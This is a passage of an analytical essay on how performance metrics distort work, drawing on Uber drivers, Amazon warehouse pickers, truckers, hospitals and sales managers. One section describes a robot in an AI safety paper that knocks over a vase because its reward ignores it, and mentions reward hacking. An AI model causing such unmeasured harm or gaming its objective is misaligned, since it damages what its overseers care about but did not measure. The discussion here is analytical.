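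The rise in pick-up times is more relevant, since refusals send requests to drivers further away. But a shortage of drivers as the state reopened would also lengthen pick-up times. The December changes applied only in California, so comparing its pick-up times with those in neighbouring states over the same months could have separated the two causes. Uber's announcements compare California only with earlier periods in the same state.

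#### Five of the last ten

In May 2021 Uber began penalizing drivers again for declining trips. Drivers could see the fare and destination in advance only if they had accepted at least five of their last ten requests, and a cancellation counted as a declined request. Uber said its tests showed that this improved pick-up times, but did not say by how much.

Under the rule, a driver can still turn down half of his requests and keep the trip details, provided he spaces out the refusals. Each new request pushes the oldest of the ten out of the count. If he has accepted exactly five and the oldest was one of them, he must accept the next request or fall to four. If the oldest was a refusal, he can decline again and stay at five. The app displayed the running count and warned drivers when they were one request away from losing the details. A driver at the limit might therefore game the metric by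 taking a bad trip just to protect his count.

One driver's account suggests that the stakes were higher outside California. *Uber Changes Rules for California Drivers…Again*, a post on the drivers' blog The Rideshare Guy, quotes him complaining that he had to accept at least 85 per cent of requests over 30 days, and hold gold status, to see the same information. He thought California's threshold of five out of ten requests was a good deal by comparison.

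Strict rules of this kind also hide which trips pay too little for the trouble, because drivers' refusals show this only when they can decline freely. *Effect of trip attributes on ridehailing driver trip request acceptance* (2024) found that drivers were more likely to accept a request when the surge price was higher, and less likely when the trip was shared. Long pick-ups discouraged them more when the trip was short. Drivers' personal characteristics and employment status made no significant difference. The study recommends changing the trips, through better matching or extra pay for unattractive ones. It didn't examine a change in acceptance rules, so it can't show whether extra pay would shorten waits more than a penalty does. But if drivers accept bad trips because they fear losing a benefit, the acceptance rate is a poor guide to which trips need extra pay.

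Uber later moved partly in this direction. In *More transparency with Upfront Fares* (September 2022), it announced that drivers in some California cities would see the fare and destination whatever their acceptance rate. Fares in those cities would also no longer depend only on fixed rates for time and distance, so Uber could pay more for trips that drivers tended to refuse. Because the change began in only some cities, anyone with the trip records could compare pick-up times there with those in the rest of the state, as Gong and colleagues did with the branches. But because Uber again changed the fares and the acceptance-rate rule together, the comparison would measure their combined effect.

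## Safety and quality lost to measured speed

Uber could check its acceptance rule against pick-up times, which were a close measure of what it wanted. But a metric that rewards speed may cause harm that nobody measures well, such as damaged goods or back injuries.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, wanted to explain why employers pay fixed wages even when they have good, objective measures of output and workers respond strongly to incentive pay. They argued that most jobs involve several tasks, and that rewarding one changes how much effort workers put into the others.

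### Speed and care at one shared cost

Take a picker who divides her effort between speed, s, and care, c. A unit of speed is ten items an hour above a basic pace of 250. A unit of care means that she checks and properly lifts another 20 per cent of the items. She has her own reasons for both, since she wants to keep her job and doesn't want a bad back, and each unit of either is worth $6 an hour to her. Her employer adds a bonus of b dollars an hour per unit of speed. The strain of the work, also in dollars an hour, is

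½s² + ½c² + ½sc.

The last term makes speed and care compete, because the faster she works, the more each unit of care costs her. She adds care until one more unit would cost her as much as it is worth, which is where 6 = c + ½s. Rearranged, this is

c = 6 − ½s.

Each extra unit of speed therefore reduces her care by half a unit. She chooses her speed in the same way, so 6 + b = s + ½c, and solving the two equations gives s = 4 + 4b/3. The bonus makes her faster and less careful, although she wants to avoid a bad back as much as before.

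Now let a unit of speed be worth $4 an hour to the employer, and a unit of care either $5 or $8. The last two columns show the joint gain, which is the value of the work to both of them minus her strain. They leave out the bonus because it only moves money from the employer to her.

| Bonus per unit of speed | Items an hour | Items handled with care | Joint gain if care is worth $5 | Joint gain if care is worth $8 |
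|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 290 | 80% | $60.00 | $72.00 |
| $1.50 | 310 | 60% | $61.50 | $70.50 |
| $3 | 330 | 40% | $60.00 | $66.00 |
| $6 | 370 | 0% | $48.00 | $48.00 |

An extra unit of speed brings the employer $4 but loses half a unit of care. If care is worth $5 per unit, the extra speed is worth $1.50 after the loss, and that is the best bonus. If care is worth $8 per unit, the loss cancels the whole gain, and the best bonus is zero. The item count is accurate in every row, so a better scanner wouldn't improve the result. Measuring and rewarding care would, and so would better shelves that let the worker be quick and careful at once, because they would shrink the last term in the strain.

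For an Amazon picker near the bottom of the ranking, the threat of discipline works the same way as the bonus. The recommendations in the table hold only if somebody counts all the harm from lost care. An employer that doesn't bear most of the losses from a serious shoulder injury will push workers harder than recommended.

### Comparing injury rates

The model predicts that pressure for speed will reduce care, but not by how much. Most of the evidence on Amazon comes from the December 2024 report by the majority staff of the Senate HELP Committee. The staff calculated injury rates from records employers send to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator. The rate is the number of recordable cases per 100 full-time workers a year, calculated by multiplying the number of cases by 200,000 and dividing by the hours worked. A case is recordable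 if, for example, the worker needs more than first aid or misses work.

In 2023 Amazon's warehouses had 6.54 cases per 100 workers. The average was 4.8 for all American warehouses and 5.4 for those with at least 1,000 employees. Amazon prefers the comparison with large warehouses, and argued in its reply to the Committee that this is fair because the buildings it includes have 1,400 employees on average.

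Amazon employs nearly 80 per cent of the people who work in warehouses of that size, so the average it compares itself with is largely its own. If its rate in those warehouses were 6 and everyone else's were 3, the average would be 5.4, and Amazon would look only 11 per cent worse than average despite having double its competitors' rate. The Committee's staff instead compared Amazon with all other warehouses and found that its rate was nearly double theirs in every year from 2017 to 2023. That comparison has its own weakness, because it sets Amazon's large warehouses against many small ones.

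Amazon's main argument is that if speed caused injuries, they would have risen as deliveries got faster, whereas its American recordable injury rate fell by 28 per cent between 2019 and 2023. Starting from 2019 makes the fall look larger, because that year's rate was 24 per cent higher than the 2017 rate. Measured from 2017, the fall is about 10 per cent. More recent figures are better, with Amazon reporting in March 2026 that its American warehousing rate had fallen by 39 per cent in six years.

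Amazon says it delivers faster because it keeps products closer to customers, not because it pushes people harder. If so, delivery speed is a poor measure of how fast a picker works, and even a large fall in injuries wouldn't show whether picking faster is safe.

Companies also differ in the goods they handle, their machinery and how many of their workers are new, and they may differ in which injuries they record. They have a stake in their injury rates, which exclude injuries that need only first aid. The Committee alleges that Amazon's on-site first aid staff delayed sending injured workers to doctors, which kept some injuries out of the count. Amazon denies this. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press, in *Amazon Prime Day is a major cause of injuries for warehouse workers* (2024), that a six-month OSHA investigation had found "no intentional, willful, or systemic errors" in its records.

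Comparing warehouses within Amazon removes some of these differences. Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran did this in a 2025 study described in IBTimes UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* (2026). Their data included records from more than 150 warehouses between 2016 and 2019. Sites with robots had 40 per cent fewer severe injuries than conventional ones but 77 per cent more non-severe injuries, such as strains. The researchers found evidence that faster work contributed to the increase. This would fit with robots taking over the heavy lifting and leaving people with quicker, more repetitive work. But the robotic sites may also have differed from the others in ways besides their machinery, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pace.

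### Amazon's internal studies of pace and injury

Amazon has better data than any outsider, but its own teams disagreed about what the data showed. In 2020 a team called Project Soteria tried to explain why injuries had fallen 40 per cent below 2019 levels early in the pandemic. It tested 42 factors using 28 weeks of records on about 423,000 employees. Work rate was among the factors most strongly correlated with injury. In some facilities, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first write-up for slowness. The team also concluded that pausing discipline for slowness had helped to reduce injuries, and that each additional 15 hours of flexible time off lowered the chance of a reported injury by 15 per cent.

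The team asked to keep the pause in place while it studied the question further. Senior leaders refused and asked for ideas that would reduce injuries "without negatively impacting rate/productivity". The team then began to study what it called the "injury-productivity trade-off".

Amazon says that it never used Soteria's work and that its economists found the analysis flawed. In 2022 another internal team, Core AI, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It found that workers who averaged 250 items an hour had an injury rate nearly half that of workers who averaged 100. Core AI suggested that some people were both slower and more prone to injury, and called this "frailty".

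Core AI conceded that it couldn't follow individuals over time, so some of the slow workers in its data may have been slow because they were already hurt. The same problem weakens Soteria's result on write-ups. If a picker with an aching shoulder slows down, gets a write-up and reports the injury a week later, the write-up appears to have caused the injury.

The two findings could both be true. A skilled picker may be faster and safer than an unskilled one, and either could still face a higher risk of injury if a manager made her work faster. Only a comparison of the same picker at different speeds is relevant to whether a demanding target causes injuries, and Core AI had no data on the rates managers expected.

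Amazon could use its own records to test whether pressure causes injuries. In October 2020 it reduced the share of workers who faced automatic write-ups from the slowest five per cent to the slowest three, and it later went back to five. Workers who ranked between the two cutoffs were exempt from automatic write-ups in the meantime. If pressure causes injuries, their injury rate should have fallen during that period, relative to that of slightly faster colleagues, and risen again afterwards.

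Another internal project, Elderwand, looked at back injuries among pickers at robotic sites. Pickers averaged 2,398 picks in a ten-hour shift. The team recommended a limit of 1,940, or about 216 an hour allowing for breaks, and estimated that this would lower the risk of musculoskeletal disorders (damage to muscles, joints and tendons) by 19.1 per cent.

That estimate is somewhat doubtful. The drop from 2,398 picks to 1,940 is itself 19.1 per cent, so the team seems to have assumed that risk falls in exact proportion to picks. But the team also estimated that each extra 100 items raised injury risk by 0.7 to 0.9 per cent. At that rate, the limit would lower the risk by only 3 or 4 per cent.

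Amazon's own witness testified that the software in the Elderwand pilot had been unable to enforce the limit on picks. Because the pilot didn't reduce the number of picks, it can't show whether fewer picks would have reduced injuries. Amazon nevertheless says the pilot showed that Elderwand's forced breaks didn't work.

In a small trial of job rotation at a Washington state warehouse in spring 2021, pickers spent at least a quarter of each shift on a different job, and musculoskeletal disorders fell by half. Their pick rate first dropped from 300 to 260 an hour, then rose above 300. The trial covered only one site for three months, so the evidence is thin, but it suggests that speed and safety conflict less when workers vary their movements.

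### What judges and regulators decided

Washington's labour department had issued Amazon four citations for hazardous work at sites in DuPont, Kent and Sumner. Judge Stephen Pfeifer dismissed them in 2024. The trade association Washington Retail reported in *Judge clears Amazon in high-profile warehouse safety probe* (2024) that he found no substantial link between high injury rates and specific jobs. A state appeals board upheld the decision that October. The department planned to take the case to a higher court, according to the Bend Bulletin's *Amazon scores another victory in WA warehouse safety trial* (2024).

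A few months after Pfeifer's ruling, Amazon announced a settlement in which OSHA withdrew all but one of its ergonomic citations against the company.

These outcomes count against the Committee's more confident claims. The judge heard six weeks of testimony, including criticism of Soteria, while the Committee worked from interviews and 285 documents that Amazon agreed to provide. But he was deciding whether the state had proved its case at three sites, which is a narrower question than how pace affects workers across more than a thousand warehouses. Pressure for speed probably raises the risk of strains in repetitive jobs, but nobody outside Amazon can say by how much.

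### State laws on quotas

Some legislatures acted without waiting for a better estimate. California's law, in force since January 2022, covers employers with at least 100 workers at one warehouse or 1,000 across the state. These employers must describe in writing each quota and any punishment for missing it (Proskauer, *New California Law Imposes Strict Limits on Warehouse Distribution Centers*, 2021). They may not set a quota that prevents workers from taking breaks or following safety laws.

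Legal 500's *Warehouse Quota Notice Laws* (2026) lists similar laws in New York, Minnesota, Washington, Oregon and Connecticut, and one in Rhode Island that takes effect in January 2027.

In terms of the model, telling a picker her quota leaves the reward for speed in place and may strengthen it, because she now knows exactly what she has to reach. The ban on quotas that keep workers from taking breaks or following safety rules does more, because it sets a minimum level of care that can't be sacrificed for speed.

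Connecticut goes further. According to the National Law Review's *Attention Connecticut Warehouse Employers* (2026), it forbids quotas that measure output over less than a full workday and quotas based solely on ranking workers against one another. The first rule lets a picker make up for a slow hour. The second seems aimed at schemes like Amazon's weekly comparison, though an employer might keep the ranking by adding another condition to the quota.

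Most of what is known about these laws concerns enforcement. California fined Amazon $5.9 million in 2024 over two warehouses. New York's labour department was investigating Amazon's Staten Island site in November 2026, according to Irizarry Aponte's *State Probes Alleged Amazon Safety Violations at Staten Island Warehouse*. One worker there complained that supervisors had told them to keep to 150 units an hour while managers called 250 the "new normal" in internal messages. Amazon says it complies with the law.

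There seems to be no study of whether the laws have reduced injuries. Because the laws took effect at different times, researchers could run a difference-in-differences comparison between states, using the injury records that warehouses already file. This comparison would miss part of the effect if Amazon changed its practices nationally in response to California's law. Better record-keeping could also raise the number of reported injuries in the states with new laws.

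### Truck drivers and the electronic log

American rules limit how long truck drivers may drive before they rest. For decades drivers kept their logs on paper, and many cheated. Congress then required electronic logging devices, which connect to the engine and record when the truck is moving. The government expected the devices to prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year, mainly by reducing fatigue, according to the University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*.

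Electronic logging devices made drivers' hours much harder to falsify but did not record speed in the log, and many drivers are paid by the mile. With a paper log, a driver could cover 720 miles in 12 hours at 60 miles an hour and write down 11 hours, the legal maximum. With an electronic log, he has to average about 65 miles an hour to cover the same distance legally.

*Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021) examines the effects of the electronic log requirement, using crash records and data from four million roadside inspections. Most of the largest trucking companies had installed electronic logs before they had to, so the study uses them as a comparison group for smaller companies and independent drivers, whose monitoring changed when strict enforcement began in April 2018.

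Drivers affected by the rule broke the limits on hours far less often. But they committed more unsafe driving offences, such as speeding, and crashes did not fall and may even have risen. Scott and colleagues call this offence displacement, a term from criminology for when people who can no longer commit one offence turn to another.

The finding on hours is the most secure, because the device directly prevents that kind of cheating. The rise in speeding offences may be partly due to officers paying more attention to how people drove when they found fewer faults in the logs. Crashes are rare, so estimates of the effect on them are less precise, but the results show no sign of the large reduction the government had promised. FreightWaves' *Federal law designed to make trucking safer may have aggravated worst issues* reported that the government could not confirm an improvement in safety.

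### Better driving at Uber

Measurement can also go with better work. *Service Quality in the Gig Economy* (Athey, Castillo and Chandar, 2019) compared UberX drivers with taxi drivers who took passengers through the same app. The taxi trade relied more on screening drivers before they started, while Uber relied more on customer ratings and incentives. The researchers judged driving quality using telematics, data on a vehicle's movement that can reveal habits such as hard braking.

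UberX drivers drove better than the taxi drivers on comparable trips. The two groups might simply have been different kinds of people, but other results suggest that feedback mattered too. Drivers improved after Uber notified them that their rating had fallen below a threshold. Telling drivers how they had driven in the past also helped, especially those who had driven badly.

Customers rate the whole ride, so a driver who frightens her passenger to save two minutes may get a lower rating. The equivalent for the picker would be a reward for care. The rating worked even though most UberX trips received five stars. A rating that barely distinguishes good drivers from average ones can still influence a driver who is close to losing access to the app.

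The arrangement depends on passengers noticing bad driving, and they may miss some of it, such as a driver glancing at a phone. Telematics can detect what passengers miss, but only if the driver leaves the software on, and some delivery contractors have ordered drivers to turn it off. Pressure for speed does not always harm the person served, as the four-hour hospital target showed. The effect depends on whether working faster reduces the care the person needs or delivers it sooner.

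### Negative side effects in AI

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a similar problem, "negative side effects", in which an AI system harms parts of its surroundings that its objective leaves out. In the paper's example, a robot has to carry a box across a room with a vase in the way. If the designer rewards the robot only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over whenever that is the quickest route.

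"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" treats negative side effects as a separate problem from reward hacking. In its example, a robot knocks over a vase while moving a box across a room. The robot does move the box, just as a warehouse picker who lifts badly does pick the items, so a check for false entries would find none in either record. In both cases, the objective omits the thing that gets damaged, and a stronger reward for the measured task can make the damage worse.

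One proposed remedy is to penalise the robot for changing its surroundings. This penalty is hard to design because the robot has to change something to do its job. The ban on quotas that prevent workers from taking breaks avoids part of this difficulty because it protects only breaks, rather than everything the quota leaves out.

Unlike the robot in the example, whose objective gives no weight to the vase, the picker already values care because she is risking her own back. She often knows that she is hurting it hours or weeks before an injury appears in any record, so her employer can ask her which tasks cause pain. She is more likely to give a useful answer if she expects the employer to slow the work than if she expects a write-up.

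## Whether close metering weakens the motive to work well

Crowding out occurs when added control or reward weakens a person's own motive to do good work. This differs from Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model, in which a picker under pressure for speed lifts less carefully but wants to protect her back as much as before. *Negative Effects of Extrinsic Rewards on Intrinsic Motivation* (Gerhart and Ledford, 2013) defines an intrinsic motive as one that arises from performing the task, such as a feeling of mastery. Pay and recognition are extrinsic because they come from outside.

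Effort diversion and crowding out can look the same while the pressure lasts, because workers take less care in both cases. Once the employer removes the stakes, a picker who had only diverted her effort should go back to lifting properly, but one who has stopped caring should not. A picker may also have come to see the count as the purpose of the job and keep chasing it without any reward.

| What happened under the metric | Measured work after the stakes go | Unmeasured work after the stakes go |
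|---|---|---|
| Effort diversion | Returns to its old level | Recovers |
| Crowding out | May fall below its old level | Stays low |
| The metric replaced the goal | Stays high | Stays low |

The test can mislead because habits take time to fade. Careless lifting a week after a bonus ends is weak evidence that the bonus weakened the motive to work well. What people learned about their employer during the scheme can also affect how they work after it stops.

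### Control as distrust and reward as a warning

An employer who imposes a check may be telling workers that she expects the worst of them. Falk and Kosfeld (2006) tested this in a laboratory in *The Hidden Costs of Control*. The player acting as the worker started with 120 points, and the player acting as the employer started with none. Each point the worker gave up brought the employer two. The employer could leave the amount to the worker or impose a minimum, and workers stated in advance what they would give in each case.

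In an experiment, workers gave their employer less when she imposed a low minimum than when she left them free. When the available minimum was 5 points, they gave about 12 on average if she imposed it and about 25 if she didn't. With a minimum of 10, they gave 17.5 and 23. Imposing a minimum helped the employer only when it was 20, raising the average from 17 points to about 25. If workers were purely selfish, any minimum would have helped her, because they would have given nothing when left free. Workers also gave more under a minimum of 10 when the experimenters had set it than when the employer had chosen it, which suggests that they resented the distrust more than the limit.

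The players were strangers with small sums at stake, and the effect shrank when Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012) repeated the experiment four times with the two lower minimums. They mostly found that control discouraged some people, but usually too few to cancel its benefit to the employer.

Rewards can also convey information. In Bénabou and Tirole's theory in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation* (2003), the person offering the reward knows something that the worker doesn't, such as how unpleasant the task is or how good she is likely to be at it. The worker therefore treats the offer as evidence of what that person knows.

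Suppose a recruit would get $6 worth of satisfaction from a task and thinks the effort is equally likely to cost her $2 or $8. She expects a cost of $5, so she expects to be $1 better off doing it. Her manager knows the cost is $8 and offers a $4 bonus, as managers at this firm do only for tedious jobs. She infers from the offer that the cost is $8, and now expects to gain 6 + 4 − 8 = $2. The $4 bonus has made the task only $1 more attractive. If the manager later withdraws it, she is left with 6 − 8 = −$2 and no longer wants to do the task. This matches Bénabou and Tirole's conclusion that such incentives are weak reinforcers in the short run and negative ones in the long run.

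The recruit would have found out how tedious the task was after a shift or two anyway. A picker in her second year learns nothing about picking from a new bonus, although she might learn what her manager thinks of her. This mechanism should therefore matter most for new tasks and new staff.

The size of the reward also matters. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) describes, alongside its better-known study, an experiment in which people received 60 Israeli shekels for attending and then answered 50 IQ-test questions. Those promised a further 0.10 shekels (about three American cents) per correct answer did worse than those who heard no mention of extra money. Those promised one or three shekels per correct answer did best. A trivial payment may lead people to treat a favour as a badly paid job, while a decent one more than makes up for any loss of motivation.

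### The fine for late parents

The day-care study in *A Fine is a Price* comes closer to testing this because it introduced a fine and later removed it. Ten private centres in Haifa closed at four in the afternoon, and a teacher had to wait with any child whose parents were late. In the fifth week of the study, six of the centres, chosen at random, began charging 10 shekels per child for a delay of ten minutes or more. The fine was about $2.70, less than a babysitter earned in an hour. Twelve weeks later, the centres dropped it without explanation.

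| Average late pick-ups per centre per week | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–8, first month of the fine | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| Weeks 13–16, last month of the fine | 19.5 | 9.5 |
| Weeks 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Lateness more than doubled and stayed high for the four weeks after the fine ended. The usual explanation is that the fine crowded out parents' reluctance to take advantage of a kind teacher, because they now saw her staying late as a service they could buy. To explain why lateness stayed high after the fine ended, Gneezy and Rustichini needed a further assumption, "Once a commodity, always a commodity."

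Gneezy and Rustichini also offered an explanation that does not depend on the parents' kindness. The contract didn't mention lateness, so parents who were late too often might fear something drastic, such as the centre expelling their child. They learned from the small fine that the manager was mild and would probably do nothing worse. They still knew this after she dropped the fine, so they kept arriving late. Gneezy and Rustichini concluded that their data could not rule out either explanation.

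Neither account implies that fines usually backfire, and Gneezy and Rustichini didn't claim that they do. A French city later charged late parents a fine that rose with the delay and with family income, kept exclusion as a last resort, and explained the burden that lateness put on staff. Lateness did not rise there as it had in Haifa. The threat of exclusion fits the information account and the appeal on behalf of staff fits the other account, so the French case doesn't show which is right.

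### Hospitals that stopped watching

Nurses and doctors have strong reasons of their own to wash their hands, but in hospitals they follow hand-washing guidelines less than half the time on average. Staats, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring*, studied a system that recorded individual caregivers' hand-washing. They followed more than 5,200 caregivers at 42 hospitals for over three years, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *What studying hand-washing is teaching about compliance*.

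Hand-washing compliance rose sharply at first, then gradually declined. KevinMD's *Solving health care's hand-washing puzzle* (2018) reports that after three years it was back to its level in the first month of monitoring. That was still well above the level before monitoring, and the researchers projected that the gain would have taken ten years in all to disappear. So individual monitoring improved compliance on balance while it lasted.

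Some units then stopped monitoring individuals but kept recording how often people used the dispensers. Staats and colleagues found that hand-washing fell below its level before the monitoring. If monitoring had built a habit, hand-washing should have stayed up, and if it had only added a temporary incentive, the rate should have returned to where it began.

Crowding out predicts this pattern. Diverted effort can't easily explain it, because hand-washing was the measured task and caregivers had no new target to draw them away from it. Gaming can't explain it either. If a nurse had been pressing the dispenser on her way past to improve her record, stopping would only return the count to its starting point.

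However, the units that stopped monitoring were not chosen at random. Managers who had lost interest in hygiene might have stopped monitoring and also let standards slip. Staff may also have taken the end of monitoring as a sign that hand-washing no longer mattered much, just as the parents in Haifa may have taken the fine as a sign of leniency. Either could explain the decline in hand-washing even if no one had lost motivation while being monitored.

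Randomised removals of incentives give cleaner evidence, though usually about people with less at stake. Benndorf, Rau and Sölch (2019) paid people a piece rate for a laboratory task and then replaced it with a one-time payment. Performance dropped significantly because some of the men cut their effort substantially. The women kept performing well, and men who had never had the piece rate showed no such drop. In a trial of attendance awards with 15,329 participants in American schools, the announced awards did not improve attendance on average, and attendance worsened after the chance of winning one had passed.

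### An attendance prize in a laundry

*Motivational Spillovers from Awards* (Gubler, Larkin and Pierce, 2016) found that an attendance prize at an industrial laundry weakened workers' motivation for work the prize didn't cover. One of a company's five laundry plants started a monthly draw for a gift card. Workers could enter if they had no unexcused absences and had not been late that month.

People who had often been late became more punctual, but they also gamed the rules. An earlier version of the research, *The Dirty Laundry of Employee Award Programs* (2013), found that some workers called in sick to stay eligible. It also found that workers were more punctual only while they could still win, so the scheme didn't create a habit of better attendance.

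More surprisingly, productivity also fell among workers who had been punctual or highly productive all along. In the 2013 version, the estimated fall was 6 to 8 per cent for these workers and 1.4 per cent for the plant as a whole. Those who were already punctual could qualify for the draw without extra effort, so they had no reason to move effort away from the laundry. They appear to have resented a prize for colleagues who had only just started arriving on time.

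This is crowding out in a broad sense. The punctual workers felt less inclined to do more than they had to for an employer that seemed unfair, though they probably didn't enjoy folding sheets any less. The damage also spread to a task the award didn't mention, which has a rough parallel in AI training. Only one plant ran the scheme, so some local event could explain part of the fall.

### A counter beside the sewing machine

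Metering can also make work more absorbing. In *A Numbers Game*, Ranganathan and Benson (2020) studied an Indian garment factory that made men's trousers and jackets. In 2012 managers installed devices on a few lines that counted each worker's output in real time. They installed them overnight and without notice, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business's *The Good and Bad of Measuring Worker Output in Real Time*.

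Productivity rose on the trouser lines and fell on the jacket lines. Ranganathan and Benson argue that workers turned the count into a private game, much as Roy's machinists did with making out. Sewing trousers is simple, and the count captured most of what it takes to do it well. Jackets take more varied skill, so the count left out much of what their makers took pride in, and playing for a higher count discouraged them.

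The jacket makers' count went down, which points to weaker motivation. If they had only diverted effort from care to speed, it would have gone up. Fear of a higher quota would also lower the count, but the trouser makers would presumably have had that fear too. The comparison rests on a few lines in one factory, and trousers and jackets may differ in more than complexity, for instance in who sews them.

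The result makes it harder to predict what happens in the warehouse. Picking seems more like making trousers than making jackets, and some pickers may enjoy trying to beat their own rate. But the garment workers' counter was not tied to a rule about the slowest five per cent, and trying to beat a rate is less fun when a worker can lose her job for being too slow.

### When the number becomes the goal

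Accounting researchers study surrogation, the tendency to lose sight of what a measure stands for and treat the measure as the thing itself. Surrogation doesn't reduce effort, but it changes what people think good work is. For example, a call-centre supervisor whose firm wants solved problems but measures average handle time might, after some years, pick the agent with the shortest calls to train new staff, even though nobody will reward her for the choice. She now thinks a short call is a good call, so she isn't cheating.

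In two experiments reported in *Lost in translation*, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) found that people acting as managers surrogated less when their pay depended on several measures of the same strategic aim than when it depended on one. Having several imperfect measures makes it harder to mistake any one of them for the aim. In *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2013), they found that managers who had helped choose the strategy also surrogated less.

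*Surrogation*, a later study of measurement and mental effort, found that a measure can cause surrogation even when pay isn't tied to it, partly because keeping the goal in mind takes more thought than following the number. *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives* found that people who showed more brain activity and took longer to respond surrogated less. This correlation doesn't establish that making managers think longer would make them surrogate less. But if a measure alone can cause surrogation, an employer that removes the bonus and keeps the dashboard may not undo it.

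In *Value Capture* (2024), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes something similar in people's own lives. A relative of his went on a long European holiday with two friends who wore Fitbits, wristbands that count steps. The friends refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and cancelled dinners because they hadn't reached their daily goals. Nguyen guesses that they never decided steps mattered more than opera or friendship. He calls this value capture, which happens when someone with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers a simplified, usually numerical, version of them, and the simplified version takes over their reasoning.

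Surrogation harms the firm, which loses sight of its strategy, whereas value capture harms the person even if the firm benefits. A nurse whose idea of good care came from the patients she had met may replace it with one that somebody designed for administrative convenience. Nguyen writes that in such cases "we buy our values off the rack". He makes a philosophical argument supported by examples, so we can't tell from it how often this happens at work.

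Both ideas blur the line between gaming and honest effort, because a worker who no longer distinguishes the number from the work couldn't say which she was trying to improve. She would also keep her score up after it stopped carrying rewards or penalties, so an employer that watched only the metric would think she was its most committed worker.

### How large and how general the effect is

*A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2022) combined 94 samples of workers and found no evidence that monitoring improved performance, but found that it increased stress. Workers had better attitudes when employers monitored them openly and less invasively.

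Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) combined 70 samples and found much the same result. The correlation between monitoring and performance was −0.01, effectively zero. Monitored workers had slightly lower job satisfaction (−0.10), slightly more stress (0.11) and slightly more counterproductive behaviour, such as deliberately wasting time (0.09). Even the largest of these correlations, 0.11, accounts for only about 1 per cent of the variation in stress between people. The two reviews draw on overlapping research, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

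An average effect near zero could mean that monitoring seldom matters, or that gains in some jobs cancel losses in others. The garment factory would add one gain and one loss to such an average. The averages are evidence against the idea that close metering generally destroys the will to work, since performance should then have fallen. They are equally strong evidence against the expectation, held by some employers, that monitoring alone will improve performance.

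The broadest evidence on rewards comes from *Intrinsic Motivation and Extrinsic Incentives Jointly Predict Performance* (Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford, 2014), which pooled 183 samples, with more than 200,000 people, from schools, workplaces and sport. People who enjoyed a task more tended to do it better, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.45, whether or not they had an incentive. This suggests that rewards don't routinely eliminate intrinsic motivation, because if they did, it should have stopped predicting performance among people who received them.

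The link between enjoying a task and performing well was weaker when the incentive depended directly on performance, as a piece rate does, than when it was indirect, like a salary. Crowding out may explain this. But a piece rate also gives people who dislike the task a reason to work hard, which narrows the performance gap between them and the enthusiasts even if the enthusiasts are just as motivated as before.

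Gerhart and Ledford, who write for people who design pay schemes, suggest in an article subtitled "More Smoke Than Fire" that the harm pay does to motivation is exaggerated. For ordinary wages and bonuses, the evidence is closer to their view than to the claim that pay spoils work. Most of the striking demonstrations of harm involve a few shekels, laboratory points or a gift card. A warehouse wage is a different kind of payment, and few people would pick items for pleasure without pay. The hospital study is harder to dismiss, because it followed thousands of professionals at their real jobs and the loss appeared in the behaviour that monitoring was meant to protect.

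Cerasoli and colleagues also found that incentives better predicted how much people produced, while intrinsic motivation better predicted the quality of their work. An employer that weakened its workers' intrinsic motivation might therefore see no change in items per hour. The effects would be more crushed boxes and less help for new starters, neither of which Amazon's scanners count.

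## Gaming by managers and contractors

A picker's supervisor usually has a target too, and so does the supervisor's manager. Their results are mostly the sum of the results of the people below them. Supervisors and managers also decide how hard to press their staff, and they often check or submit the records. An employer may therefore rely on them to catch false figures that they benefit from.

Contractors can be in the same position. Suppose a parcel company hires contractors, who hire drivers. The company wants parcels at the right door by evening, so it counts the scans that mark parcels as delivered and pays contractors a bonus for a high count. The contractor decides who gets shifts, so the driver has to finish her route. Economists would call the contractor the company's agent, because it carries out the company's task, and the driver's principal, because it sets the driver's task.

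### Why punishing the driver isn't enough

A driver has a few undelivered parcels at the end of her shift. If she scans them as delivered and drops them off the next day, she gets home earlier, which is worth $4 to her, and the contractor keeps a $30 bonus. The company audits one shift in ten and fines drivers $100 for false scans, so she loses $10 on average each time she cheats. The table compares cheating with scanning honestly.

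| | Driver's gain | Contractor's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Driver cheats on her own | 4 − 10 = −$6 | $30 |
| Contractor pays her $8 to cheat | 4 + 8 − 10 = $2 | 30 − 8 = $22 |
| Contractor threatens to cancel a shift worth $50 | −$6 if she cheats, −$50 if she refuses | $30 if she cheats |

The fine deters the driver if the contractor doesn't intervene. But if the contractor pays her between $6 and $30 to game the metric, both gain at the company's expense. To prevent such a deal by fining only drivers, the company would have to set the fine above $340, so that her average loss exceeded the $34 that she and the contractor gain together. To outweigh the threat, the fine would have to exceed $540. The contractor loses nothing when the company catches her, and it can hire another driver.

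Fining the contractor works better. If each shift with false scans costs the contractor $310 when the company finds out, the contractor loses $31 on average to gain $30, so it has no reason to pay or threaten anyone. This assumes that the contractor can't influence the audit. If it supplies the records that the auditors read, and this cuts the chance of detection to one in fifty, its average loss falls to $6.20 and cheating becomes profitable again. The company therefore also needs a record that the contractor doesn't control, such as the location of each scan.

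### Sales managers close to a quota

A manager can game a target without anyone falsifying anything. *Do Agents Game Their Agents' Behavior?* (Benson, 2015) studied sales managers at 244 firms that used the same online service to calculate pay. The firms gave each manager a yearly quota based mainly on his team's combined sales. They also let managers decide whom to dismiss and when to lower a salesperson's own quota, because managers can often tell bad luck from low ability.

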